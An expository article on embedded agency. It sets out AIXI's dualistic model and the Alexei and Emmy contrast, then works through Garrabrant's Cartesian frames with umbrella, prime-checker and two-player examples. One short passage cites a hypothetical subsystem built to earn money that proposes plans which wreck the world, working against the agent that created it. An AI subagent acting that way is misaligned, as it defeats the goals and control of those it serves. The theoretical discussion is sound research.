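# Embedded agency: dividing one world into agents and environments, at several levels and over time

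## The agent outside its environment and the agent that is part of it

Embedded agency is the problem of how to describe an agent that is a physical part of the world it models and acts on, as every person and every robot is. The best-developed theories of rational choice start instead from a dualistic model, in which the agent and its environment are separate things that exchange actions and observations, and the theorist draws the line between them before the agent makes any choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is the usual statement of the problem, an informal survey of what goes wrong when that line is missing.

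### The interaction loop and AIXI

The standard dualistic model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from rewards. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the agent and environment interact at discrete time steps. At each step, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and finds itself in a new state. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over the whole run, which may mean giving up some now for more later. In many versions, the agent receives only an observation, such as a camera image, instead of the full state.

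The agent acts in the loop according to its policy, a rule that fixes its action in every situation it can distinguish. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011), the policy is a function from the history of actions and perceptions to the next action.

AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined, is the purest form of the loop. It starts out knowing nothing about its environment except that some computer program could generate it. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines AIXI's action in cycle $k$ by a formula of one line, which is easier to follow in two steps. The first step gives a total weight $Q$ to a sequence of percepts $p_1$ to $p_m$, where a percept $p_i$ is an observation $o_i$ together with a reward $r_i$:

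$$Q = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,p_1 \dots p_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each $q$ is a program that could be the environment, and $U$ is a universal computer, a machine that can run any program. Fed with the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, the program $q$ puts out observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The sum takes in only those programs whose output is the sequence under consideration, and gives each the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. Simple environments therefore count for more: a program of 10 bits has 1,024 times the weight of one of 20 bits. The second step uses these weights to pick the action:

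$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{p_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{p_{k+1}} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{p_m} (r_k + \dots + r_m)\, Q$$

The bracket adds up the rewards from the present cycle to the last one, $m$. To its left, the formula alternates between picking the best action and averaging over what the agent might perceive next, in the order these would happen. AIXI learns by dropping programs from the sum once their output contradicts the history.

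No computer can run AIXI in full. AIXI is only limit-computable, which means that a machine could approach the right action through better and better guesses, but with no way to confirm that a guess is right. Hutter therefore treats AIXI more as a definition of ideal behaviour than as an algorithm.

An earlier model shows best how complete the separation is. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines (the abstract computers of mathematical logic) that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, which the environment reads, and the environment writes perceptions on the other, which the agent reads. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot reach, so nothing that happens in the environment can change how the agent computes. Hutter also notes that the two machines are symmetrical until reward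 is introduced. One machine has to maximise the reward and the other does not, which gives a reason to call the first one the agent.

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain what is missing from this picture. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes in button presses and puts out pixels. He is clever enough to hold in his mind the whole of every game he might be playing, and he can only be unsure which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

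AIXI is in Alexei's position, and Hutter, who invented it, agrees. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. They also compare it to a person playing a video game, who does not think the game is simulating him.

Unlike Alexei, Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, so she has no function whose inputs she can compare. Which action she takes is a fact about that world, and since she will take only one, it is unclear what it means for her to choose an action that is "better than the rest".

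The two cases also differ mathematically. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026), the models of the environment alone and of the agent alone each take an input from outside. The joint model covers both and takes no outside input. It gives probabilities for the sequence of actions and observations that the coupled system produces, so one cannot insert a different action into it to see what follows.

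Alexei's screen and controller mark where he ends and the game begins, but Emmy has no equivalent. Her world is much larger than she is and may even contain copies of her. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots that run the same program and have had the same experiences, and ask whether the first should act as though her decision controlled both. The answer depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". A theorist who sets up a decision problem and then tries out different agents in it has already drawn that boundary by dividing the world into an agent-shaped hole and everything around it. In their view, most of the difficulty lies in making this division, and Emmy, who is inside the world, cannot simply observe that it is a function of what she does.

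Emmy also lacks room for a full model of the world. In a world of ten switches, three of which make up the agent, the agent has 8 possible states and the world has 1,024, so the agent cannot have a separate state for each way the world could be. A complete model would also have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself. Bayesian learning ordinarily starts with a collection of complete hypotheses about the environment and eliminates those that the evidence contradicts, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that Emmy cannot store even one accurate hypothesis.

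A commenter on the web version of *Embedded Agency* objected that a part can mirror a whole exactly, as in fractals, which contain perfect miniatures of themselves. The reply was that fractals need infinite sets, while real computers have finite memory. That seems right, and the switches example shows the same limit. But the limit rules out only an exact model. Emmy can still hold a rough one, which may be enough for many decisions.

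Finally, Alexei can treat himself as an unchanging, indivisible atom, while Emmy is made of the same material as her surroundings. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) takes this literally and treats the environment as a computation that, among other things, simulates the agent step by step. An agent with parts can improve itself, but it can also damage its own goals in the attempt, and its parts can work against each other. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that wants to save the world sets up a subsystem to make money for that purpose. The subsystem is a second agent, though Alexei's theory has room for only one, and it proposes plans that make money but wreck the world.

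Demski and Garrabrant sort these difficulties into four fields of research: how an agent can choose without a function from actions to outcomes, model a world larger than its model, pass its goals on to a more capable successor, and keep its own subsystems working toward its goals. They warn that the four are closely connected. All of them involve the line between agent and environment, which people who build learning systems already move to suit their purposes.

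The rule in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* is that whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside it. By that rule, a robot's motors and sensors belong to its environment, and so do a person's muscles. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, however much the agent knows about what lies beyond it. One exercise in the same chapter is to decide where to draw the boundary for someone driving a car, and whether there is a fundamental reason to prefer one location or the choice is free. The actions could be movements of the wheel and pedals, torques on the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. The choice has consequences either way. Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that a pre-processing step can be counted as part of the agent or part of the environment, and that this decision changes the value function,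 which measures how much reward to expect. It can also change the performance guarantees that theorists derive for what is really the same problem.

So one may ask how many ways a single world can be divided into an agent and an environment, and what stays the same across these divisions. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) treats this formally, with each frame being one way of dividing the world.

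Agents also occur inside other agents. In a complicated robot, one agent may make high-level decisions that form part of the state facing a lower-level agent. A corporation acts, and so do its sales department and the assistant who works there. Can we treat an agent inside a larger agent, or inside what had counted as the environment, as the agent, and everything else as its environment? Most agents also decide more than once, so we need a way to represent a sequence of decisions. A policy combines them into a single object, which an agent could in principle choose once, at the start. We could also represent each decision separately, with its own set of alternatives.

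### Worlds, partitions and choice functions

A few notions from set theory are enough to state these questions exactly. A possible world is one complete way things could go, usually a whole history. Suppose only two facts about an evening matter: whether a visitor comes and whether the porch lamp is on. Then there are four possible worlds, (visitor, on), (visitor, off), (nobody, on) and (nobody, off), and W is the set of all four.

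"Complete" here is relative to a level of description. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a set of worlds that specify whether Amy has a sandwich or spaghetti for lunch, but not the colour of her socks. A more detailed set would split the sandwich world in two, one with red socks and one with yellow.

A function assigns to each member of one set exactly one member of another. For example, the cost of electricity is a function on the set of worlds W if it is 1 in every world where the lamp is on and 0 in every world where it is off. A function can also take pairs as input, such as one that takes the householder's act (lamp on) and the state of the environment (a visitor comes) and returns the world (visitor, on). Alexei has a function that takes his act and the state of his environment and returns a world, but Emmy does not.

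A partition divides a set into non-overlapping cells that together cover it. Sorting W by whether a visitor comes gives two cells of two worlds each. Sorting by whether the lamp is on gives a different pair of cells. Sorting by whether the lamp matches the visit gives a third pair, with (visitor, on) and (nobody, off) in the same cell. "A visitor comes" and "the lamp is on" do not make a partition, since both hold in (visitor, on) and neither holds in (nobody, off). One partition is finer than another if it splits the other's cells further, and the finest puts each world in its own cell. W has only four worlds but fifteen partitions, and the set alone gives no reason to prefer any of them.

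Partitions represent what an agent can tell apart. A householder who looks out of the window before touching the switch knows which cell of the visitor partition she is in, and her act then determines which world in that cell becomes actual. A choice function picks one world from each cell, so each choice function is a policy for the householder. With two cells of two worlds each, there are 2 × 2 = 4 such policies.

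| Policy | World picked if a visitor comes | World picked if nobody comes |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp always on | (visitor, on) | (nobody, on) |
| Lamp always off | (visitor, off) | (nobody, off) |
| On for a visitor only | (visitor, on) | (nobody, off) |
| On for an empty porch only | (visitor, off) | (nobody, on) |

The sets from which a choice function picks may also overlap. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty cans. It can search or wait when its battery is high, and search, wait or recharge when its battery is low. "Search" and "wait" appear in both sets, so the sets are not the cells of a partition, but a choice function can still take one action from each. There are 2 × 3 = 6 ways to do so, one for each policy in which the robot always does the same thing at the same battery level.

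We can also sort W by whether the lamp is on. A choice function on these cells describes a visitor who sees the lamp before deciding whether to come. The householder's rule and the visitor's rule each make sense alone, but together they can be inconsistent. If the householder has the lamp on exactly when a visitor comes, the remaining worlds are (visitor, on) and (nobody, off). If the visitor comes exactly when the lamp is off, the remaining worlds are (visitor, off) and (nobody, on), so no world obeys both rules. The interaction loop avoids such conflicts by putting the moves in order. On the shared tapes that Hutter describes, one machine has to write a symbol before the other can read it.

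## Choosing whether to carry an umbrella: several divisions of one set of worlds

The householder has four policies and the visitor has four, which makes sixteen pairs. Twelve of these pairs leave exactly one possible world, two leave none, and two leave more than one. If the householder turns the lamp on exactly when a visitor comes, and the visitor comes exactly when the lamp is on, then (visitor, on) and (nobody, off) both fit these policies, and nothing determines which becomes actual. If the visitor cannot see the lamp, she has only two policies, to come or to stay away, and each of the eight resulting pairs leaves exactly one world.

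A Cartesian frame is a division of the world in which each of the agent's options, combined with each state of the environment, results in exactly one world.

### A frame as a matrix

Formally, a frame $C$ over a set $W$ of possible worlds consists of two sets and a function:

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

$A$ is the set of the agent's options and $E$ is the set of environment states. The function $\cdot$ gives the world $a \cdot e$ that results from option $a$ in state $e$. If both sets are finite, a matrix can show the frame, with a row for each option, a column for each state and a world in each entry.

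Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, explains the theory through an agent that decides whether to carry an umbrella on a day that may be rainy or sunny. The four possible worlds are ur, us, nr and ns, where u means umbrella, n no umbrella, r rain and s sun. In the first version, the agent chooses without knowing the weather.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
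| No umbrella | nr | ns |

The matrix does not represent time or signals passing between the agent and the environment, so Garrabrant avoids calling the rows actions. A row is one way the agent can choose to be, which could be a single hand movement or a policy for a whole year.

The usual models give an agent outputs. In a frame, their place goes to the properties of the world that the agent can make true or false. A property is a subset of $W$, so "the agent has an umbrella" is the set {ur, us}. The agent can ensure a property $S$ if at least one row lies entirely inside $S$, and it can prevent $S$ if at least one row lies entirely outside. A property is controllable if the agent can do both:

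$$\mathrm{Ensure}(C) = \{S \subseteq W : \exists a \in A\ \forall e \in E,\ a \cdot e \in S\}$$

$$\mathrm{Prevent}(C) = \{S \subseteq W : \exists a \in A\ \forall e \in E,\ a \cdot e \notin S\}$$

$$\mathrm{Ctrl}(C) = \mathrm{Ensure}(C) \cap \mathrm{Prevent}(C)$$

This makes it somewhat less important to settle where the agent stops. In a frame, a speaker can control both the movement of her mouth and the words that come out, so nobody has to decide which is her real output.

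In the umbrella matrix, the agent can ensure seven properties: the two rows {ur, us} and {nr, ns}, the four sets of three worlds, and $W$ itself. It can control only the two rows, which means it controls only whether it has an umbrella. It cannot prevent a set of three worlds because no row consists entirely of the fourth, and it cannot prevent $W$ because no row lies outside $W$.

Observable properties take the place of inputs. A property $S$ is observable if the agent can condition its choice between any two options on $S$. For every pair $a_0$ and $a_1$, there must be an option $a$ that meets two conditions in every state $e$:

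$$a \cdot e \in S \;\Rightarrow\; a \cdot e = a_0 \cdot e, \qquad\quad a \cdot e \notin S \;\Rightarrow\; a \cdot e = a_1 \cdot e$$

So $a$ has the same result as $a_0$ in worlds where $S$ holds and as $a_1$ in worlds where it does not. Rain is not observable in the first frame, because "umbrella if it rains, otherwise none" would need a row with the entries ur and ns, which the frame lacks. The only observable sets in this frame are the empty set and $W$, which are observable in every frame because conditioning on something that never happens, or always happens, requires no extra option.

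In the second version, the agent sees the weather before it chooses.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella always | ur | us |
| Umbrella never | nr | ns |
| Umbrella only in rain | ur | ns |
| Umbrella only in sun | nr | us |

Each row picks one world with rain and one with sun, so the options are the choice functions on the weather partition, as the householder's four policies were choice functions on the visitor partition. Rain is observable because, for any two rows, the matrix also contains the row that agrees with the first in rain and with the second in sun. The agent also gains two controllable properties, {ur, ns} and {nr, us}, so it now controls whether its umbrella matches the weather.

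The matrix gives no reason to treat "always" and "never" as the basic options and "match the weather" and "clash with the weather" as policies built out of them. We could just as well start with "match" and "clash", and then "always" would be the more complicated policy, since it means matching in rain and clashing in sun.

An agent that can observe two properties can also observe any combination of them using "and", "or" and "not". For example, suppose it wants to choose $a_0$ if $S$ or $T$ holds and $a_1$ otherwise. Because it can observe $S$, it has an option $b$ that matches $a_0$ in $S$ and $a_1$ elsewhere. Because it can observe $T$, it also has an option that matches $a_0$ in $T$ and $b$ elsewhere, which is the option it wants. Observables therefore include whatever follows logically from what the agent can tell, whereas models with sensors usually separate the raw data from the conclusions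 the agent draws from it.

The definition is strict. If the last row of the second matrix is removed, the agent can still carry an umbrella exactly when it rains, but rain is no longer observable because one of the combinations is missing. Adding options can also make rain unobservable. If "umbrella always" is the agent's only option, rain is trivially observable, because any two options it might combine are the same one. Adding "umbrella never" gives the first frame, in which rain is not observable. By contrast, an agent never loses a controllable property by gaining an option, or when the theorist removes an environment state.

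### The meteor, the bystander and the agent that makes the weather

In the third version, a meteor may strike the earth before the agent is born. This adds a third column to the second matrix, with a new world, m, in every row. The agent therefore cannot ensure any property that excludes m or prevent any property that includes m, so it controls nothing.

It can still ensure {ur, us, m}, meaning that it has an umbrella if no meteor strikes. Garrabrant considers treating everything the agent can ensure or prevent as its outputs, which would avoid the odd result. He keeps to controllable properties because they have other useful features, and because the theory has an operation for assuming that no meteor strikes. This operation deletes the third column and restores the agent's four controllable properties. The example matters especially for embedded agents because almost any real agent could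 have failed to exist or could break down before it acts, so what it controls depends on which possibilities the theorist ignores.

The agent in the meteor frame can also "observe" whether the meteor strikes, even though it does not exist in the world where the meteor strikes. All the rows have the same entry in the third column, so any option matches any other there.

Two extreme cases, again without the meteor, show the same point more clearly. A bystander who has nothing to decide has a frame with one row and four columns, one for each of the worlds ur, us, nr and ns. An agent that controls the weather as well as the umbrella has a frame with one column and four rows, one for each world. The table counts the controllable and observable properties in each frame. Four worlds have sixteen subsets, and the five worlds of the meteor frame have thirty-two.

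| Frame | Options | Environment states | Controllable properties | Observable properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather unknown | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Weather known | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Possible meteor | 4 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Bystander | 1 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Agent makes the weather | 4 | 1 | 14 | 2 |

The powerless bystander observes everything, and the all-powerful agent observes only the two trivial properties. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* explains this counterintuitive result by defining "observe" as being able to condition one's choices on a property, whether or not one goes and looks. The bystander has one option, which already carries out every conditional policy that could be built from it. The all-powerful agent has too many options. If it could condition on rain, one of its policies would be to make the sun shine if it rains and to make it rain if the sun shines, and no world obeys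 that policy. The householder and the visitor ran into the same conflict, but here it arises inside a single agent.

This is a narrow sense of "observe". Two prisoners with nothing to decide have the same frame, even if only one has a window and knows what the weather is like. This loss is small for a theory of what agents can do, but the definition would be a poor account of knowledge.

### Why an agent cannot observe what it controls

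The two extremes are cases of a general theorem that no property is both controllable and observable in a frame with at least one environment state. The proof uses the fact that if $S$ is observable, then every column of the matrix lies either entirely inside $S$ or entirely outside it.

To see why, suppose some column $e$ is mixed. Then some option $a_0$ gives a world $a_0 \cdot e$ outside $S$, and another option $a_1$ gives a world $a_1 \cdot e$ inside $S$. Since $S$ is observable, the agent must have an option $a$ that copies $a_0$ where $S$ holds and $a_1$ where it does not. Consider the world $a \cdot e$.

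- If $a \cdot e$ is in $S$, then it equals $a_0 \cdot e$, which is outside $S$.
- If $a \cdot e$ is outside $S$, then it equals $a_1 \cdot e$, which is in $S$.

Both cases are contradictory, so no column can be mixed. If $S$ is controllable, one row lies entirely inside $S$ and another entirely outside. Every column crosses both rows and is therefore mixed, so $S$ cannot be observable. The proof requires at least one column. If an agent has options but there are no environment states, every property is both controllable and observable, because there is no state in which either claim could fail.

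A property can be unobservable even when every column is unmixed. In the first umbrella frame, the rain column contains only rainy worlds and the sun column only sunny ones, but the agent lacks the options it would need to condition on the weather.

If an agent can both observe and ensure a property $S$, some row lies entirely inside $S$. Every column meets that row, so by the same fact about columns, every column also lies entirely inside $S$. $S$ therefore holds whatever anyone does.

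Garrabrant takes the theorem as a hint of an arrow of time, since the facts an agent can observe seem to come before the facts it controls. A single frame gives only a hint of this order. Representing an agent that learns over time requires a sequence of frames.

### Stronger agents and equivalent frames

The umbrella frames without the meteor all divide the same four worlds. To compare them, the theory uses morphisms. Let $C$ have the options $A$ and the environment states $E$, and let $D$ have the options $B$, the environment states $F$ and a function of its own, written $\star$. A morphism from $C$ to $D$ then consists of a function $g$ that sends each option in $A$ to one in $B$, and a function $h$ that sends each state in $F$ to one in $E$. For every option $a$ in $A$ and every state $f$ in $F$, the two must satisfy

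$$g(a) \star f = a \cdot h(f)$$

So $g$ runs forward, from $C$ to $D$, and $h$ runs backward, from $D$ to $C$. In the slides of a talk, also called *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) describes a morphism as an interface through which the agent of $C$ can deal with the environment of $D$. $h$ translates states of $D$'s environment into states of $C$'s, $g$ translates the options of $C$'s agent into options of $D$'s, and the equation requires the two translations to lead to the same world. If such an interface exists, the agent of $D$ is at least as strong as the agent of $C$.

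There is a morphism from the first umbrella frame to the second that sends "umbrella" to "umbrella always", "no umbrella" to "umbrella never", and each kind of weather to itself. There is none in the other direction. Each world includes the weather, so $h$ would have to send rain to rain and sun to sun. Then $g$ would have to send "umbrella only in rain" to a row with the entries ur and ns, and the first frame has no such row.

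Similar checks show that four of the frames can be ordered from weakest to strongest: the bystander, the agent that does not know the weather, the agent that does, and the agent that makes it. A stronger agent can ensure everything a weaker one can. If every world in row $a$ of the weaker frame $C$ has the property $S$, then so does every world in row $g(a)$ of the stronger frame $D$, because each world $g(a) \star f$ equals $a \cdot h(f)$, which is in row $a$. The number of properties the agents can ensure therefore rises with strength, from 1 to 7 to 9 to 15. The numbers they can observe are 16, 2, 4 and 2, so an agent that is stronger in this sense does not necessarily observe more.

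The entries of a frame can be numbers instead of whole histories. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a driver whose "worlds" are numbers for how much she likes the outcome. The seaside road gives her 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, while the highway gives 5 in any weather. When she discovers a country road that gives 6 in any weather, her frame gains a row. A morphism from the old frame to the new one sends each original road and each kind of weather to itself.

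*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) restates the earlier ideas in terms of morphisms, including what an agent can ensure. Take a bystander whose frame has a single row, with one column for each world in $S$. An agent can ensure $S$ exactly when there is a morphism from the bystander's frame to the agent's. The map $g$ in that morphism sends the bystander's row to an option that ensures $S$.

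One can also combine frames. In the sum of two frames, the agent has all the options of both, and an environment state of the sum is a pair of states, one for each frame. Garrabrant claimed at first that the agent of a sum controls exactly what one or other of the two agents controlled. Ramana Kumar replied in a comment with a counterexample made from two 2 × 2 frames over the worlds x and y. It is easy to construct one of that size:

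$$C = \begin{pmatrix} x & x \\ x & y \end{pmatrix} \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} y & y \\ x & y \end{pmatrix}$$

The agent of $C$ can ensure x by choosing its first row but cannot prevent it, while the agent of $D$ can prevent x by choosing its first row but cannot ensure it. An agent with all four options can do both, so it controls whether x comes about.

In the product of two frames, the environment determines which one the agent faces, and the agent has an option ready for each. The second umbrella frame is such a product. One factor has only the rain column, with entries ur and nr, and the other has only the sun column, with entries us and ns. An option in the product is a pair, such as carrying an umbrella if it rains and not carrying one if it is sunny. The four possible pairs are the four rows of the matrix.

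The list *Cartesian Frames Definitions* gives another definition of observability. A property is observable if the frame is equivalent to a product of two frames, one in which the property always holds and one in which it never does. An agent that observes the weather faces two separate decisions and can make each independently.

Two frames are equivalent (technically, biextensionally equivalent) if deleting duplicate rows and columns makes them the same apart from the names of their rows and columns. Suppose the agent can carry its umbrella in either hand, and the choice of hand makes no difference to the worlds. The matrix then has two identical rows, both with the entries ur and us, which are the same option as far as this set of worlds goes. An environment with a separate column for each result of a distant football match also has duplicates if the result makes no difference to the worlds.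 Most of the theory treats equivalent frames as interchangeable, so the number of rows in a matrix does not matter by itself.

### The weather as the agent

The definition of a frame doesn't require the rows to belong to something with a mind. Swapping the two sets gives the dual frame, $C^* = (E, A, \star)$, where $e \star a = a \cdot e$. Its matrix is the transpose of the original, so the old columns become the rows.

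In the dual of the first umbrella frame, the weather is the agent. It controls whether it rains and observes nothing, just as the person controlled the umbrella and observed nothing. The dual of the second frame has two rows and four columns:

| | Umbrella always | Umbrella never | Umbrella only in rain | Umbrella only in sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | ur | nr | ur | nr |
| Sun | us | ns | ns | us |

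The weather again controls whether it rains and still observes nothing. It can't observe even whether the person has an umbrella, because the third column is mixed, with an umbrella in one world and none in the other. In this frame, whether there is an umbrella depends partly on the weather's own "choice". The two extreme frames are each other's duals, so transposing the bystander's matrix gives the matrix of the agent that makes the weather.

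Duality also reverses the order of strength. A morphism $(g, h)$ from $C$ to $D$ becomes a morphism $(h, g)$ from $D^*$ to $C^*$, so a stronger agent has a weaker environment. Hutter's two Turing machines were symmetrical in a similar way until he gave one of them a reward to maximise. Frames contain no reward, so they stay fully symmetrical, and whoever uses a frame chooses which side to call the agent.

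### Leaving out detail

We can also keep the division the same and describe the worlds in less detail. Let $p : W \to V$ be a function that sends each detailed world to a coarser one, so that every world in $V$ comes from at least one world in $W$. The coarse frame has the same options and environment states, and each entry $a \cdot e$ becomes $p(a \cdot e)$.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can ask for chocolate or not, and a cupboard that can be in any of four states.

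| | Oranges only | Apples only | Oranges and chocolate | Apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for chocolate | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| Do not ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

No two rows or columns are the same. Now suppose the agent enjoys either fruit at level 2 and chocolate at level 3, and let $p$ replace each snack by its level of enjoyment. The columns for oranges and apples become identical, and so do the two columns with chocolate. Deleting the duplicates leaves a smaller matrix:

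| | Fruit only | Fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for chocolate | 2 | 3 |
| Do not ask | 2 | 2 |

Half the environment states have gone, and for this agent none of them mattered.

A property that can be stated at both levels, such as whether it rains, is controllable in the coarse frame exactly when it is controllable in the detailed one. If it is observable in the detailed frame, it is also observable in the coarse one. But a property that is observable in the coarse frame may not be observable in the detailed one, and *Functors and Coarse Worlds* (2020) gives an example.

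A computer receives a number and has to state whether it is prime. It can work out the answer, which makes it hot, and then give either the correct answer or the wrong one. It can also answer "prime" or "not prime" without working it out, either staying cool or wasting energy first and becoming hot. In the detailed worlds, the first letter records whether the number is prime (P) or not (N), the second whether the answer is accurate (A) or inaccurate (I), and the third whether the computer is hot (H) or cool (C). The coarse worlds drop the third letter.

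| Option | Detailed: prime | Detailed: not prime | Coarse: prime | Coarse: not prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, answer correctly | PAH | NAH | PA | NA |
| Compute, answer wrongly | PIH | NIH | PI | NI |
| Say "prime" without thinking | PAC | NIC | PA | NI |
| Say "not prime" without thinking | PIC | NAC | PI | NA |
| Waste energy, say "prime" | PAH | NIH | PA | NI |
| Waste energy, say "not prime" | PIH | NAH | PI | NA |

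In the coarse frame, the last two rows duplicate the two above them. The remaining four have the same pattern as the umbrella frame with known weather, so whether the number is prime is observable. It is not observable in the detailed frame, which has no row that combines "say 'prime' without thinking" with "say 'not prime' without thinking". That row would have the entries PAC and NAC, meaning that the computer is right every time and never gets warm.

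The two cool options make primality unobservable in the detailed frame. Without them, the frame has four hot rows that contain every combination, so a machine that always runs hot observes whether the number is prime in this frame as well.

The level of description partly determines what an agent can observe. Garrabrant accepts this as a consequence of the definition, because a conditional policy has to be indistinguishable from the option it copies, and how much is distinguishable depends on how much the worlds record. This consequence seems to deserve more weight for embedded agents, because looking at something or working something out leaves physical traces in a real agent, such as heat or a change in memory. In a description detailed enough to record all of these traces, few agents with the option of not looking would observe anything by this definition. Claims about what an embedded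 agent observes therefore have to start from a coarse description.

### Savage's small worlds

Leaving out detail can also make the wrong act look best. The statistician Leonard Savage distinguished the small world in which someone frames a decision, with a manageable list of acts, states and outcomes, from the large world that contains everything relevant, including distinctions she may lack the concepts to draw. His problem of small worlds is whether the best act in the small world is also the best in the large one.

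In the example of the prime-detecting computer, the best option in the coarse frame is worse than a blind guess once temperature is included. Suppose an accurate answer is worth 1 and an inaccurate one 0. In the coarse frame, the best option is to compute and answer correctly, which gives 1 whatever the number is. If we include temperature and overheating subtracts 2, the same option gives −1 whatever the number is, while saying "prime" without computing gives 1 if the number is prime and 0 if it isn't.

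This reversal cannot happen in the snack example because $p$ merges only worlds that the agent values equally. Every option therefore has the same value in every state before and after the change, and no omitted detail can alter the ranking. But an agent can confirm that $p$ meets this condition only if it already knows how it would value the detailed worlds. Someone in Savage's position does not know this, and neither does Emmy, who has no room for the detailed model.

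Garrabrant and colleagues cite the philosopher James M. Joyce, who approached Savage's problem by refining a decision problem step by step. They expect the maps between frames to help with this approach, but they do not claim to have solved the problem. Frames make it possible to state exactly how a small world relates to a larger one, but they give no general reason to trust the small one.

### Games, Chu spaces and what the theory leaves out

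A game in normal form is a matrix whose rows are one player's strategies, whose columns are the other's, and whose entries are pairs of payoffs. A frame differs only in that its entries are worlds. Given a function for each player that assigns a payoff to every world, we can turn a frame into a game by replacing each world with its pair of payoffs, the same step that turned snacks into levels of enjoyment. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* notes, though, that it is a little strange to give the environment a payoff.

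Game theorists also use an extensive form, a tree that shows who moves when and what each player knows at that point. Listing each player's complete policies as strategies converts the tree into a matrix, which no longer shows the order of moves directly. Garrabrant describes much of his project as an attempt to recover the order of moves, and what each player knew, from the pattern of repeated entries in the matrix. He compares this to how the computer scientist Judea Pearl derives diagrams of cause and effect from a joint probability distribution. Unlike Pearl, who starts with a given list of variables, Garrabrant wants to derive the variables too, starting with only a set of worlds.

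Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces, which mathematicians were already studying as a common generalisation of matrices, ordered sets and algebraic structures. The morphisms, duals, sums and products of frames all come from the theory of Chu spaces. Some further operations on frames correspond precisely to the connectives of linear logic, a logic in which a proof can use up its premises. Garrabrant renamed Chu spaces because reading them as agents and environments raises different questions from the ones mathematicians had asked.

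Frames extend the dualistic model by letting the theorist compare several divisions of one world. Within any one frame, the agent and the environment are as separate as they are in AIXI. Garrabrant acknowledges keeping this separation, but he treats it as something the theorist imposes on the world and can exchange for another. Emmy's original difficulty was that she had no function from her acts to outcomes. A frame contains such a function by definition, so she can use the theory to see how one choice of function relates to another, but not to obtain the first one.

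The theory also assumes that the agent is free to choose any of its options, which is hard to reconcile with a physical system whose next state follows from its present one. The theory does not cover which option the agent will or should choose. In the driver's frame, the country road is better than the highway in every kind of weather, yet the highway remains one of her options because the matrix lists what she can do. A frame also contains no probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding a probability measure over environment states to later work, and without one the theory cannot express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility.

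## A player in a team: taking the perspective of an agent inside another or inside the environment

The dual frame turns the whole environment into a single agent. But an environment often contains several people, and we may want the perspective of only one. A football player's environment includes her teammates, the opposing team, the referee and the weather. To see the match from one teammate's perspective, we have to separate his choices from everything else and include hers in his environment.

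### Two players and the weather

Suppose Xavier and Yvonne each choose 0 or 1, and the weather is also 0 or 1. Neither sees the other's digit or the weather before choosing. Call the three sets of possibilities $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. A world is a string of three digits, so the set of worlds $W$ has eight members, and the function $f : X \times Y \times Z \to W$ writes the digits side by side. For example, $f(1,0,1)$ is the world 101.

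If we treat the two as a team, an option is a pair of digits and only the weather is left in the environment.

| Team | Weather 0 | Weather 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Xavier 0, Yvonne 0 | 000 | 001 |
| Xavier 0, Yvonne 1 | 010 | 011 |
| Xavier 1, Yvonne 0 | 100 | 101 |
| Xavier 1, Yvonne 1 | 110 | 111 |

For Xavier alone, Yvonne's digit is as much a given as the weather, so it belongs in the columns.

| Xavier | Yvonne 0, weather 0 | Yvonne 0, weather 1 | Yvonne 1, weather 0 | Yvonne 1, weather 1 |
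|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 |
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |

Yvonne's matrix has the same shape, with Xavier's digit in the columns.

| Yvonne | Xavier 0, weather 0 | Xavier 0, weather 1 | Xavier 1, weather 0 | Xavier 1, weather 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 001 | 100 | 101 |
| 1 | 010 | 011 | 110 | 111 |

All three matrices contain the same eight worlds and use the same function $f$. They differ only in how we group its arguments. The team's frame has options $X \times Y$ and environment states $Z$, while Xavier's has options $X$ and environment states $Y \times Z$. We get from the team's perspective to Xavier's by moving Yvonne's choice into the environment, which Garrabrant calls externalising it. Moving it back into the agent is internalising.

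The team, taken as one agent, controls far more than Xavier does alone. Xavier controls two of the 256 properties that can be defined on eight worlds, namely that his digit is 0 and that it is 1. The team controls 110, including whether the two digits match, which neither player can settle alone.

### Trading places with someone in the environment

Xavier can now reach Yvonne's perspective in two steps. He internalises her choice, which gives the team's frame, and then externalises his own:

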